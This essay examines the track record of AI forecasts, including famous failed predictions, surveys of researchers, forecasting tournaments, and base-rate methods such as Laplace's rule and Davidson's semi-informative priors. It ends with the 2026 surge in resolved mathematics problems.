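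The use date for theorem proving is 2026, at least for proofs written in Lean. A mathematician who receives one must confirm that it proves the intended statement, but can leave every step of the argument to the checkers. Proofs a model writes in ordinary language still need a careful reader.

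## Which forecasts does the list of famous failures leave out?

Translation, vision, common sense and theorem proving are well-known stories partly because they took so long. People rarely retell the forecasts that came true or were too cautious, which show that AI forecasts have not always been too optimistic. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected broad abilities far too soon. But a list of game forecasts from 1990 was mostly right, and since 2021 forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests of language and mathematics.

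### How a forecast becomes famous

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 forecasts made between 1950 and 2025, each by a different person. In all but one, the person expected success too soon. The list is presented as a curated sample and includes only forecasts that missed, so we can't use it to estimate how often forecasters fail.

Suppose researchers made 100 forecasts and half came true on time. If historians write about 20 of the 50 failures but only 2 of the 50 successes, their readers would conclude that 91 percent of forecasts fail (20 of 22), when the true share is 50 percent.

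Historians tell the stories of translation and the other old problems as warnings, so those cases have the same bias. MIT's summer vision project even became famous for a promise that its memo doesn't contain.

Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have also liked to quote forecasts that made the opposite mistake, where AI reached a milestone years earlier than predicted. The fairest evidence comes from lists of forecasts written down before anyone knew the outcomes.

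### Early goals that researchers met

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. No program could do this reliably by 2000. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, questioners who talked to a person and a machine at the same time picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. That was 75 years after Turing's forecast instead of 50, a slip ratio of 1.5, which is far lower than for the forecasts about chess or common sense.

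Researchers reached some other early goals quickly, but those goals have no well-known dated forecast, so they have no slip ratio to compare with those of the failures. In 1961 James Slagle, a student at MIT, finished a program that solved 84 of 86 integration problems, most of them from MIT's calculus exams. The same year, Minsky bet that an IBM 704 computer could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Muehlhauser quotes John Pierce of Bell Labs as replying, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" By 1965 the US Post Office had a machine that read printed addresses, though it was not an IBM 704.

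Games have a much better record of dated forecasts. In 1990 Victor Allis and two colleagues forecast how well programs would play 16 games in the year 2000. Hsu (2013), in *Games solved*, compares their list with later results. Two of the games were already solved in 1990, meaning that someone had worked out how to get the best possible result against any opponent. These are the others for which there is a clear date:

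| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Men's Morris | Solved | Solved in 1995 |
| Go-Moku | Solved | Solved in 1995 |
| Awari | Solved | Solved in 2002 |
| Checkers | Better than any person | A program took the world title in 1994 |
| Othello | Better than any person | A program beat the champion 6–0 in 1997 |
| Renju | Better than any person | Solved in 2000 |
| Chess | Equal to the world champion | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
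| Chinese chess | Better than most players | Professional level by 2007 |

Winning the checkers title took some luck, because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew due to illness after six draws. Still, the forecasts on the list did well, and the clearest miss was off by two years.

Chess was the subject of a well-known forecast that failed and a mostly forgotten one that was right. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Allis and colleagues later made the same ten-year prediction, and it took seven. They could extend a trend, because by 1990 a chess program had already beaten a grandmaster in a tournament, while Simon was extrapolating from programs that played rudimentary chess.

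### What the famous quotations leave out

Muehlhauser traced the best-known early forecasts to their original texts. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". He added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. But comparative advantage depends on what people are *relatively* best at, so they could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them. Simon still thought machines would be technologically capable of all the work by 1980, which they weren't.

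The case for dropping a famous Minsky quotation is stronger. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Brad Darrach's article also called Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also wrong if a generation is about 30 years.

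The list leaves out more careful forecasts from the same period. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from artificial neural networks within the next decade or two, and he was right. He thought first-rate machine translation would require some notion of meaning and might take a long time. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider added that the period when people and computers worked as partners might last 10 years or 500.

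A 1972 survey suggests that Shannon's caution was fairly common. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. So about three-quarters did not expect them by 1992. But the survey came at the end of the hype, and some respondents may have been more optimistic ten years earlier.

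Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. He thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon if he had studied for more than 40 hours.

He also sorted a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI by who had made them, and most came from a few social circles. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He says these three groups account for about 70 percent of the collection, which matches 46 out of 65. He gives 29 for everyone else, which would make the total 75, so the 29 is probably a misprint for 19. The error is still in the funder's current copy, Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, but the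 three groups made most of the forecasts with either number.

### Ninety-five forecasts of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasting, used an earlier version of that collection. It started with 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of those dates into a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

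The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39 percent). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

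Their most quoted finding was that experts did no better than anyone else, and it rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was therefore on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction. Armstrong then compared the groups again:

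| Who made the forecast | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though each is small. The data had other problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how Grace's research group removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, and added missing ones, for a total of 65 forecasts.

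Even clean data of this kind could not show how often forecasters are right. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast was either wrong or still open. The study is good evidence that forecasters disagreed, but it doesn't show whether forecasts about narrower problems are usually too early.

### Go and the mathematics tests

Go was the standard example of a game that computers could not play. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at it. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Hut's slip ratio is 19/100 = 0.19, and Coulom's is about 2/10 = 0.2.

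The pessimism about Go had a good basis. By Hsu's figures, a full search of Go would involve about 10^360 final positions, compared with 10^123 for chess. The trend wasn't encouraging either, since researchers in 2000 correctly expected programs to play like amateurs in 2010. AlphaGo avoided most of the search by using neural networks to suggest good moves and judge positions, and no one could have predicted from the trend in older programs' strength that this would work.

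Forecasters made a similar mistake with two tests for language models. MATH consists of problems from secondary-school mathematics contests, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, arranged for people with strong forecasting records to predict the best scores in June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

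| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Forecasters expected models to gain 6 points on the MATH benchmark and thought a score of even 20 percent very unlikely. The models gained 43 points. Steinhardt had expected less progress than the forecasters did, but he learned from that error. When he forecast MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023, the results fell near the middle of his ranges.

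These two tests are well known because the forecasts missed so badly, so they too are a biased sample. Broader surveys are a better check.

### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The table gives the years by which researchers thought AI had an even chance of success, with the last two results updated.

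| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Write a secondary-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
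| Transcribe varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

Alexander found that the researchers of 2016 had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. But half the list was not yet due when he checked, and the two mathematics milestones have since turned out to be the worst misses. In November 2025, DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90. That milestone took 9 years instead of the forecast 35, a slip ratio of 0.26. Publishable theorems took 10 years instead of 50, a ratio of 0.2.

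The 2022 answers were worse. By 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the researchers expected, and none had arrived on time or late. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the typical answer for that milestone was 2027.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Someone who always says "six years" would forecast 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the result came in 2023, the first forecast would look brilliant and the second foolish. The survey answers partly fit this explanation, because the typical forecast moved three years later between the two surveys, rather than the full six years that separated them.

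In later surveys, AI researchers moved some of their forecasts earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports that by late 2019 they expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The combined forecast in 2022 was 13 years later.

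### Forecasting for prizes, and for 2025

In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, people competed for money on 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their accuracy was poor. They scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0 for treating all outcomes as equally likely and an average of 2.17 for similar questions on the whole site.

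Forecasters did better on benchmarks in 2025. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers for predictions, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When people forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
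| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

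The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They guessed only about half the actual revenue, even though most had a strong interest in AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

### Who is too optimistic, and about what

Forecasts from the first decades were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' cleaned collection has six from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which is the collection's median. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, the chance of this would be 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, 24 years away.

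Researchers were still making optimistic forecasts in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Programs have since matched radiologists on many individual tests, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Forecasts about practical use have to account for the parts of a job that tests don't measure.

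The kind of task explains much of the difference between recent forecasts. In the 2016 survey, researchers were mostly too pessimistic about language, programming and mathematics, and too optimistic about video games and folding laundry. Language models learn from text, which was already plentiful, and a computer can check many answers in programming and mathematics, but laundry has neither advantage. However, this explanation comes after the fact. The researchers knew about both advantages in 2022 and still misjudged the order in which AI would reach milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order.

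Armstrong and Sotala also suggested distinguishing problems that need a lot of steady work from problems that need a new idea. They thought people could forecast steady work fairly well. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which they suspected was not about to be solved. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, in November 2026. Problems that need a new idea can take much longer than anyone expects or be solved suddenly, so forecasts for them need wide margins in both directions.

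People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it and to talk about it in public. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection makes experts' dates for human-level AI too early by decades. When the group compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates about ten years later. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

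Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where leading scientists hoped for major advances in one summer, with the philosopher Dreyfus's criticism of the field. It concludes that a reasonable person at the time should have trusted the scientists, even though Dreyfus was right.

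The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In 2016, Grace asked some of the researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 45 years. She asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same question, and the answer was 122 years. The wording alone could therefore change the slip ratio for the same event by a factor of 2.7.

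A correction that suits one set of forecasts can make another much worse. Simon's theorem forecast has a slip ratio of at least 3.9. If someone in 2016 had multiplied the survey's 50-year forecast for publishable theorems by 3.9, the corrected date would have been 2211.

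## What base rate do the cases give?

Multiplying a forecast by a past slip ratio can make it much less accurate, so a forecaster might instead ignore the old forecasts and count how long the problems stayed open. Translation, vision, chess and theorem proving were open for a combined 189 years. Four solutions in 189 years is a rate of about 2 percent a year, which gives a problem a 50 percent chance of being solved within about 33 years. This estimate is very uncertain because there are few cases and researchers solved several of them with the same methods.

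### The record in one table

Most of the problems have two defensible test dates. The earlier date uses an easier standard for success, such as translating single sentences or proving any well-known open conjecture.

| Problem | Forecast date | Time allowed | Test date | Years taken | Slip ratio | Use date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1954 | 5 years | 2018 or 2024 | 64 or 70 | 12.8 or 14 | not by December 2026 |
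| Vision (naming everyday objects) | 1966 | 8 weeks | 2012 or 2015 | 46 or 49 | about 300 or 320 | not by December 2026 |
| Common sense | 1985 | 10 years | 2019 or 2026 | 34 or 41 | 3.4 or 4.1 | not by December 2026 |
| Theorem proving | 1957 | 10 years | 1996 or 2026 | 39 or 69 | 3.9 or 6.9 | 2026 |
| Chess | 1957 | 10 years | 1997 | 40 | 4.0 | by 2006 |

Chess took 40 years and vision took 46, yet their slip ratios are 4 and 300. The ratios differ almost entirely because Simon allowed ten years for chess and Papert allowed eight weeks for vision. Going by the earlier test dates, the slowest problem took less than twice as long as the fastest, while the longest forecast was about 65 times the shortest.

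The five earlier ratios have a mean of about 65 and a median of 4. If a researcher now expects to solve a problem in five years, multiplying by the mean gives more than 300 years, while multiplying by the median gives 20. The ratios would vary less without the vision memo, but translation's would still be three times that of chess, partly because Dostert allowed half as much time as Simon.

### Problems solved per year of waiting

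The simplest alternative is to assume that the hazard rate is the same for every problem in every year. The best estimate of the rate is then the number of problems solved divided by the total years they were open. With the earlier test dates for translation, vision, chess and theorem proving, the total is 64 + 46 + 40 + 39 = 189 years, so the estimated rate is 4/189, or about 2.1 percent a year.

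The half-life is the time by which a problem has an even chance of being solved. It equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, or about 33 years. The average wait is longer, at 189/4, or about 47 years, because a few problems stay open for a very long time.

Four cases are too few to establish a precise rate. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 4.6 percent a year, which corresponds to half-lives of about 120 and 15 years. If the true rate were at the low end, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of solving four problems in a total of 189 years or less, and at the high end there would be the same chance of taking at least that long.

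The calculation leaves out common sense because people disagree most about that test date. The next table adds it, then applies stricter finish lines.

| What counts as done | Solved | Total years open | Rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test dates, without common sense | 4 | 189 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Earlier test dates, all five problems | 5 | 223 | 2.2% | 31 years |
| Later test dates, all five problems | 5 | 269 | 1.9% | 37 years |
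| Later test dates, common sense still unsolved | 4 | 269 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Use dates | 2 | 291 | 0.7% | 101 years |

The choice of test date makes little difference, but the half-life is about three times as long if people must be able to rely on the system without checking it. The last row includes three censored cases (translation, vision and common sense), which have no use date. They add 72, 60 and 41 years to the total but no solved problems. Dropping them would leave only chess and theorem proving, with a combined 118 years, and would cut the half-life from 101 years to 41. With only two solved cases, the 95 percent interval for the last row runs from roughly 30 to more than 800 years.

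The total also depends on when counting starts and whether it includes years with little research. American funding for translation research nearly disappeared for about twenty years after the ALPAC report. Subtracting those years would shorten the half-life in the first row from 33 to 29 years, although some research continued in that period.

Choosing different problems changes the answer much more. The eight games with clear dates on Allis's 1990 list took a total of 67 years from 1990, which gives a rate of 8/67, or 12 percent a year, and a half-life of under six years. That rate is somewhat too high, because it leaves out games without a clear date. Chess, which is in both groups, stayed open for 40 years after Simon's forecast but only 7 after Allis's, because programs were already beating strong players by 1990. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a new problem is more like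 chess in 1957 or chess in 1990.

### Laplace's rule

Under a constant rate, a problem has the same chance of being solved next year whether it has been open for one year or fifty. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession also takes into account how long the problem has been open.

Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the *N* days so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives a 100 percent chance that it will rise tomorrow, which is far too confident if *N* is three. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the same as adding one day with a sunrise and one day without to the count before dividing.

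For an unsolved problem, each year without a solution counts as a failure. After *n* such years, the chance of a solution in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). For a problem that has been open for ten years, the chance is 1/12, or 8.3 percent.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He found that it gives absurd answers for the early years. In 1956, when the field began, it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Those odds are absurd because people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

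The answers also depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last. With two-year attempts, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83 percent, and with one-month attempts it is 99 percent. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that gives a problem open for *n* years a chance of *m*/(*m* + *n*) of being solved in the next *m* years, whatever the unit of time. But a problem posed yesterday would still have an even chance of being solved by tomorrow. Davidson compares this kind of reasoning to guessing that a month-old building will probably stand for another month. We expect the building to last much longer because we know about other buildings.

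### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's version of the rule lets the forecaster bring in that kind of knowledge. It has four inputs:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance of success on the first attempt, written as 1/*X*. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- **Virtual successes:** a number, *v*, that controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. A higher number means the forecaster was more confident about the problem's difficulty at the start, so failures change the estimate less. Laplace's rule uses 1.
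- **Start time:** the date from which failures count as evidence.
- **Trial definition:** what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year of sustained research.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*X* + *n*/*v*). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success. With one virtual success (*v* = 1), the estimate falls to 1/200. With 0.1 it falls to 1/1,100, and with 10 only to 1/110. Davidson thinks 0.1 lowers the estimate much too fast, because it gives 1/600 after just fifty failures, which are not that surprising at a rate of 1/100. He thinks 10 lowers it too little, because a hundred failures are somewhat surprising at that rate, with a chance of about 37 percent. He prefers values from 0.5 to 1.

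With one virtual success, the chance over several years has a simple formula. The next year fails with probability (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*), and the year after that with probability (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1). When we multiply these fractions, the top of each cancels the bottom of the one before. After *k* years, the chance that every year has failed is (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *k* − 1), so the chance of success within *k* years is

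*k*/(*X* + *n* + *k* − 1)

If a problem has been open for ten years (*n* = 10), the chance of solving it in the next five (*k* = 5) is 5/(*X* + 14).

| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year | Chance within five years | Years until even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1/12 = 8.3% | 5/16 = 31% | 11 |
| 1/25 | 1/35 = 2.9% | 5/39 = 12.8% | 34 |
| 1/50 | 1/60 = 1.7% | 5/64 = 7.8% | 59 |
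| 1/300 | 1/310 = 0.3% | 5/314 = 1.6% | 309 |

The four old problems had a constant rate of 4/189 a year, or about 1 in 47, so 1/50 is the closest match. A constant rate of 1 in 47 would give a 10 percent chance of a solution over five years. The 7.8 percent in the table is lower mainly because ten years without a solution are some evidence that the problem is hard.

### Which first-trial probability to use

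The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, gives Davidson's best guess for it as 4 percent, but the report's central value is 1/300, or about 0.3 percent, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The 4 percent is probably Davidson's result for the chance of AGI by 2036. With 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020 and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Using 4 percent as the first-trial probability would give our ten-year-old problem a 12.8 percent chance of being solved over the next five years, eight times the chance from Davidson's central value.

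Davidson reached 1/300 by comparing AGI with past achievements. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists advances such as antibiotics, the periodic table, steam power and the path from the first aeroplanes to the moon landing. They took an average of 78 years, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. He then lowered it, partly because AGI may be unusually ambitious. He cut it threefold because everything on the list had succeeded, and a fair list would have included failed research programmes.

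Other comparisons gave similar values. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggests a value below 1/130, and notable mathematical conjectures, which have a half-life of over a century, suggest about 1/170. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

1/300 may be too low for a single research problem, since AGI would have to do nearly everything people can do. The old AI problems are closer in scope and give a rate of about 1/50, but they are also a biased sample. Historians remember them because they took so long, which makes the estimated rate too low. But researchers eventually solved all four by at least one standard, which makes the rate too high if some problems of this kind never get solved.

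Davidson allows for that possibility by giving some probability to the goal being impossible. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that our ten-year-old problem has no solution, and a 1/50 chance of solving it in the first year if it does have one. A soluble problem would still be open after ten years with probability 49/59, or 83 percent, while an impossible one certainly would be. Ten years without a solution therefore raise the chance that it is impossible to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.83), or 23 percent. This lowers the chance of a solution in the next five years to 6.0 percent, from 7.8 percent if we assume the problem is soluble.

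The start time matters less for a young problem. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of solving it within the next five years rises from 7.8 to 8.5 percent if serious work began five years ago instead of ten. For AGI, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes no noticeable difference if the first-trial probability is 1/1,000, because 64 failures would hardly have been surprising.

The definition of a trial can matter more. A calendar year is a crude unit, since a thousand researchers should get more done in a year than ten. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work researchers have done so far. If that total grows by 4.3 percent a year, which he takes as typical of research, there are about four trials a year. If it grows by 11 percent, his figure for AI, there are about ten. This definition raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from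 4 to 8 percent. A definition based on the computing power used to train the largest AI system raises it to 15 percent, though part of that increase comes from giving weight to a later start time. His final estimate, which combines the three definitions, is 8 percent.

### The objection to counting years as trials

Both the constant rate and Davidson's method treat each year of research as another trial with the same underlying chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called this worthless for predicting a specific invention. The commenter argued that the first attempts at any invention have practically no chance of success, and that the chance stays low until people have the necessary materials and knowledge, after which success soon becomes almost inevitable.

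Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials before carbonised cotton worked. If he had tried cotton first, he would have succeeded at once, so each material really was a bit like a lottery ticket. The first commenter answered that Edison's tests came at the very end of the light bulb's development. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. By Edison's time, dozens of working designs existed, and the remaining task was to make one cheap and durable enough to sell.

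The old AI problems fit the critic's account better than they fit a constant rate. Nobody solved any of the four in less than 39 years. At a constant 2.1 percent a year, each problem would have a 44 percent chance of staying open that long, so the chance that all four would is 0.44^4, or about 4 percent. Counting only the years after the 35th, the four problems took a combined 49 years to solve, a rate of about 8 percent a year. Picking the 35th year after seeing the dates exaggerates the jump, and historians' preference for slow cases may explain some of the lack of early solutions. But the record contains no evidence that a problem of this kind has a 2 percent chance of being solved in its tenth year.

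Davidson agrees that a constant chance of success is unrealistic, and suggests two ways to change the model. It can start at a later date, when success has become possible, or it can divide the goal into several parts and require all of them, so that the chance starts near zero and rises. He also argues that the inputs determine most of the result, and that another reasonable model with the same inputs would change his estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

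These replies work better for AGI than for a young problem. In one of his examples, AGI has three independent parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/60. The chance of finishing all three within *N* years is then (*N*/(*N* + 59))^3. For the first hundred years this comes to 25 percent, the same as for a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/300, so the two models start from similar views of the difficulty. Their forecasts at different ages are:

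| Years already failed | Period ahead | Single goal | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 16 years | 4.2% | 5.8% |

After 64 years the models give roughly the same chance, because two of the parts might well be finished by then. After ten years the single-goal model gives three times the chance that the other model does. The five-year figures in the earlier table are therefore probably too high for a young problem that needs several separate advances, unless researchers have already made most of them.

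### Fewer than four independent cases

The 95 percent interval of 15 to 120 years is calculated as if each solution were a separate event, but several had causes in common. By the earlier test dates, neural networks that learned from large amounts of data on powerful computers solved vision, translation and common sense between 2012 and 2019. The solutions to theorem proving and chess came in 1996 and 1997, from EQP and Deep Blue. These programs were unrelated, but both relied on searching far more possibilities than earlier computers could.

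The four cases in the main estimate therefore look more like two events, one based on fast search and one on learned networks. If they are only as informative as two independent cases with the same average wait, the interval for the half-life widens to about 12 to 270 years. Using the later test dates doesn't help much, because learned networks then produced every solution except chess.

The shared cause also makes the durations hard to interpret. Dostert, Papert, and Lenat and colleagues made their forecasts in 1954, 1966 and 1985, but the solutions came within seven years of one another. Translation took 64 years and common sense 34 largely because the translation forecast came 31 years earlier, so the difference is weak evidence of which was harder. If someone had first posed one of these problems in 2005, the same networks might have solved it after about a decade.

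Dependence also matters within a single problem. Suppose our ten-year-old problem has two unsolved parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and so a 7.8 percent chance of being solved within five years. If the parts are independent, the chance of solving both is 0.078 × 0.078, or 0.6 percent. If any advance that solves one would also solve the other, the chance is 7.8 percent. For vision and translation, assuming that the parts would be solved together would have been much closer to the truth, although a researcher in 1990 would have had little reason to assume it.

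## Does an old base rate hold once AI does the research?

A base rate per calendar year is useful only if future years contain about as much effective research as past ones. In mathematics, that stopped being true in 2026. At the old rate, about 0.3 problems on the list of the 100 most-discussed open problems would have been solved in six months, but 32 were. AI systems now also do alignment research. They have done well where a computer can score the result and badly on two open-ended questions, so mathematics is probably a poor guide to how much alignment research will speed up.

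### A half-life of 117 years

In 2014 AI Impacts listed the mathematical conjectures it found on Wikipedia, with the dates when people had proposed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020. Some conjectures were still open, and therefore censored cases, so AI Impacts drew a Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool of survival statistics that estimates the share of problems still open at each age. With five made-up conjectures it works like this:

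1. Someone solves one of the five after 20 years. The share still open falls to 4/5, or 80 percent.
2. Another conjecture is only 40 years old and still open. It leaves the count at that age without lowering the share.
3. Someone solves one of the remaining three after 60 years, so the share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53 percent.
4. Someone solves one of the remaining two after 90 years, which gives 53% × 1/2, or 27 percent.
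5. The last conjecture is still open after 150 years, so the curve stays at 27 percent.

The three solved conjectures took 57 years on average, but that average leaves out the two that are still open. When those are included, the share unsolved doesn't drop below half until year 90.

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the Wikipedia data closely. Such a curve means a constant hazard rate, here 0.693/117, or about 0.59 percent a year.

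Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate too high, or if it was unusually hard, which would make the rate too low. The far end of the curve also depends on very few conjectures. Bergal still suggests that the rate could inform a first guess about open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

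### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. The 117-year half-life implies about 0.3 resolutions in that time (100 problems × 0.0059 per year × 0.5 years).

Differences between the two lists could explain part of the gap. Wikipedia's list includes very old conjectures that few people work on. A ranking by mentions favours problems that mathematicians are writing about now, and those may be closer to a solution.

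But the ranked list's earlier history is consistent with the older rate. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of its problems, and never more than four in a year. If about 100 were open at any time, the AI Impacts half-life implies about 20 resolutions over those 34 years (100 × 0.0059 × 34). A forecaster using that figure would therefore have done reasonably well for 34 years. Then the yearly rate on the same list rose from less than one to 64, an increase of at least 70-fold.

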